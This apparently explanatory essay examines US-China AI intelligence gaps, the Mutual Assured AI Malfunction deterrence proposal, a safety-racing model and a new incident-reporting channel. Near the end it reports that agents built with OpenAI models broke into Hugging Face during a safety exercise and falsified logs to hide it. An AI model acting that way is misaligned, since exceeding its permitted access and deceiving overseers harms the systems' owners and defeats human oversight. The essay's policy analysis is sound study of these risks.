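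China's leading AI companies are now more open about their methods than their American counterparts. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture, the computing used to train it or the training method, citing competition and safety. It also kept the method behind o1 secret.

| | DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Published | Withheld |
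| Training method | Published in detail | Described in outline |
| Weights | Free to download | Withheld |
| Training data | Described in general terms | Described in general terms |
| Chips used for training | Published | Withheld |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Very few at release | Published at length |

In the last row, the Americans are more open. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long accounts of what their models might do wrong, and Anthropic has described attackers it cannot stop. Chinese companies have generally published much less of this kind. Some American developers are also open about their methods. The Allen Institute releases the training data for its Olmo models as well as the weights, so they are more open than DeepSeek's, though well behind the frontier. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, but not the details of how it trained them.

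The United States can learn a great deal about how Chinese companies train their public models, but very little about China's military projects, total chip stock or unreleased models. Its knowledge of training methods depends on those companies continuing to publish. If DeepSeek kept its next method secret, the United States would need the kind of human sources it lost between 2010 and 2012.

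## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a strategy that relies on spying

The United States can learn very little about the AI models that China has not released, yet one of the best-known plans for preventing a war over AI depends on such knowledge. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival become dominant. If each side expects this, neither should try to dominate. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own.

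### Why a state might attack a data centre

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might make their nuclear weapons useless. A promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure them.

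Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A recursion might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

The claim about nuclear weapons is open to doubt. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave some warheads, possibly dozens, for retaliation. A state might still fear a rival's superintelligence for economic or conventional military reasons, but it would have less cause to see it as a threat to its survival.

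Under MAIM, sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to physically damaging a data centre. The attacker would act before its rival succeeded, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it matters little whether the victim can prove who sabotaged it.

### What happens if the research is hidden

The threat restrains a state only if the state expects its rival to detect a dangerous project, distinguish it from ordinary work, and stop it in time. If the state can hide its project, the threat gives it no reason to hold back. A rival that can't tell a hidden project from no project may start a secret one of its own or attack on suspicion, even if the other state has held back.

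A rough calculation, from neither side of the debate, shows how likely detection must be for the threat to work. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the project in time and *w* the chance that sabotage then stops it. Let *G* be the value of dominance to the state that attempts it, and *L* how much worse off sabotage would leave that state than if it had never tried.

**an attempt is worthwhile if (1 − dw) × G > dw × L**

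Suppose *G* is three times *L*. The threat then deters only if *dw* is above 75%. If sabotage works nine times in ten, spies have to detect at least 83% of such projects in time. If secrecy cuts detection to 40%, *dw* falls to 36% and the attempt is well worth making.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that a state that halts its own project loses it just as surely as if a rival had destroyed it. If so, *L* is close to zero, and even 99% detection would not deter the state.

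Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should aim the threat at especially risky methods, above all a recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would have something to lose. They add that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, who would have to divert resources from research to protection. Aiming the threat at specific methods is a good answer about *L*, but it lowers *d*, because spies must now distinguish a recursion from ordinary AI research on the same kind of chips.

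### Seeing inside the data centre

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold, who also argues for military-grade security at AI laboratories, explains why a rival's progress would be hard to detect. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction emphasises computing power, chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials from two American administrations. Analysts would have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for them to make sense of it. A state close to success would also have good reason to spread false information that it was behind.

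The United States could see a threat where there is none or miss a real one. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and prepares an attack. In the opposite case, American spies miss a powerful new architecture and Washington does nothing. Before China's 1964 nuclear test, American analysts had photographed the test site but misjudged which plant was supplying the fuel, which shows how hard it is to identify the right target.

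Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right, but a doctrine of attacking on warning gives states more chances to act on a mistake. Their better defence is that a state would start with minor sabotage and go further only if its rival persisted. An early mistake might then ruin a training run rather than start a war, provided the victim also saw the sabotage as minor.

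Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, which fits what is known about foreign staff, travel limits and the security of American companies. Spying would therefore make the threat more effective against the United States than against China, unless the United States could learn enough from the methods Chinese companies publish to compensate.

MAIM also conflicts with the usual advice on security. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", which makes sabotage feasible. They want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A company that reached RAND's level 5 would keep out thieves, but also the spies whose reports are supposed to reassure Beijing. Arnold points out that the same spies could steal the secrets they were sent to monitor.

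### Thresholds and targets

A government also has to decide when it has seen enough to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for one would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds for action. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate is based on experience.

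Hendrycks and Khoja also think a threshold can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a recursion could begin inside one company without any outward sign. The grid's survival also doesn't show that the nuclear threat protected it.

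Whether sabotage would work depends on how much the attacker wants to destroy. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to fragile chip supply chains, and to data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. These claims are compatible, since stopping one project requires much less destruction than eliminating an industry. But the attacker would need to know which buildings the project used and whether its developer kept copies of the weights elsewhere.

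Mazarr also warns that the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to block an attack, so the threat of one gives both sides a reason to hurry. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches the other's work for signs of danger.

Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and would prepare its infrastructure and population for accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Neither plan requires knowing exactly when to strike. Mazarr bases his on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment decides the contest. If he is wrong, the United States could be bound by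 a promise not to attack the AI projects of a rival about to overtake it for good.

His plan still needs spies, because he wants the best possible knowledge of Chinese AI programmes. He expects intelligence on AI to become more important than reports on a rival's armed forces. He also suggests hiding and dispersing American AI facilities. If China did the same, American intelligence would find China's programmes harder to follow.

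### Does seeing a rival make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to challenge the assumption, shared so far by both sides of the debate, that better knowledge of the rival is desirable. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

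According to *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them (how much each team minds another winning), especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about one another.

A small invented race shows how this can happen. Two laboratories each have an ability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The laboratory with the higher score wins:

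**score = ability − safety level**

The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster if that laboratory wins. Enmity is at its maximum, so each laboratory considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that each laboratory knows only its own ability. If its rival reasons the same way, its best choice is a safety level of half its ability. A laboratory with ability 1.6 would choose 0.8, which gives it an 80% chance of winning and a 64% chance of winning safely. Choosing 1 would guarantee that its AI was safe but cut its chance of winning to 60%. Choosing 0.6 would guarantee that it won, but its AI would have only a 60% chance of being safe. Either change would leave it worse off, with a 60% chance of winning safely.

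Now suppose each side can see the other's ability. The follower will give up all its safety if it must to win, so the leader can keep only as much safety as the size of its lead allows.

| Abilities of the two laboratories | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

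When the laboratories can see each other's abilities, the close race becomes far more dangerous and the lopsided one becomes safe. More visibility does not always raise the average risk, which also depends on the model's assumptions. If abilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the average would be 67% whether or not the laboratories could see each other's abilities.

Chinese and American models are months apart, which is closer to the first row than to the second. But the example leaves out sabotage, and under MAIM governments watch each other's projects so that they can make a reckless attempt fail. This might reduce the risk if a government could reliably stop a dangerous project it saw. Otherwise, seeing the project would only give it an incentive to rush.

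Theft has a similar effect in this kind of race because it raises the follower's ability. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the Soviet Union's gain in speed from atomic spying as slight. In a close race, though, even a slight gain could use up most of the leader's margin for caution.

### Safety work before there is a lead

Some people had suggested that a developer should make AI more powerful first and deal with safety and control just before it reached strong general intelligence. In reply, Ord advised doing safety research alongside other AI work, because leaks would leave almost no lead time for it later.

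The advice to start safety work early holds even where leaks help a rival little. A developer that stopped every spy could still lose its lead to independent research, as OpenAI largely did within about four months of releasing o1-preview. A developer also cannot know in advance how long its lead will last or how long the safety work will take.

### Agreed disclosure

Governments can also share some of the information they would otherwise have to steal. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the "China-U.S.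 AI Dialogue". The United States said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would take place in November.

The Greek news site InfoCom reported that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. In a recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

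Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Protecting it may be difficult, because a rival that receives a report that agents have broken into a company also learns what those agents can do.

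Incident reports would not reveal whether either side had begun a recursion, so they can't replace the spying that MAIM needs, but inspections might. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and argue that only the threat of sabotage will make states accept such measures. The September agreement was much more modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that its limited results may already be near the most that US-China relations allow. He said China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

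In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the new dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the direct channel. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. If these exchanges take place, they could make it easier for both sides to be cautious without either learning how far ahead it is.
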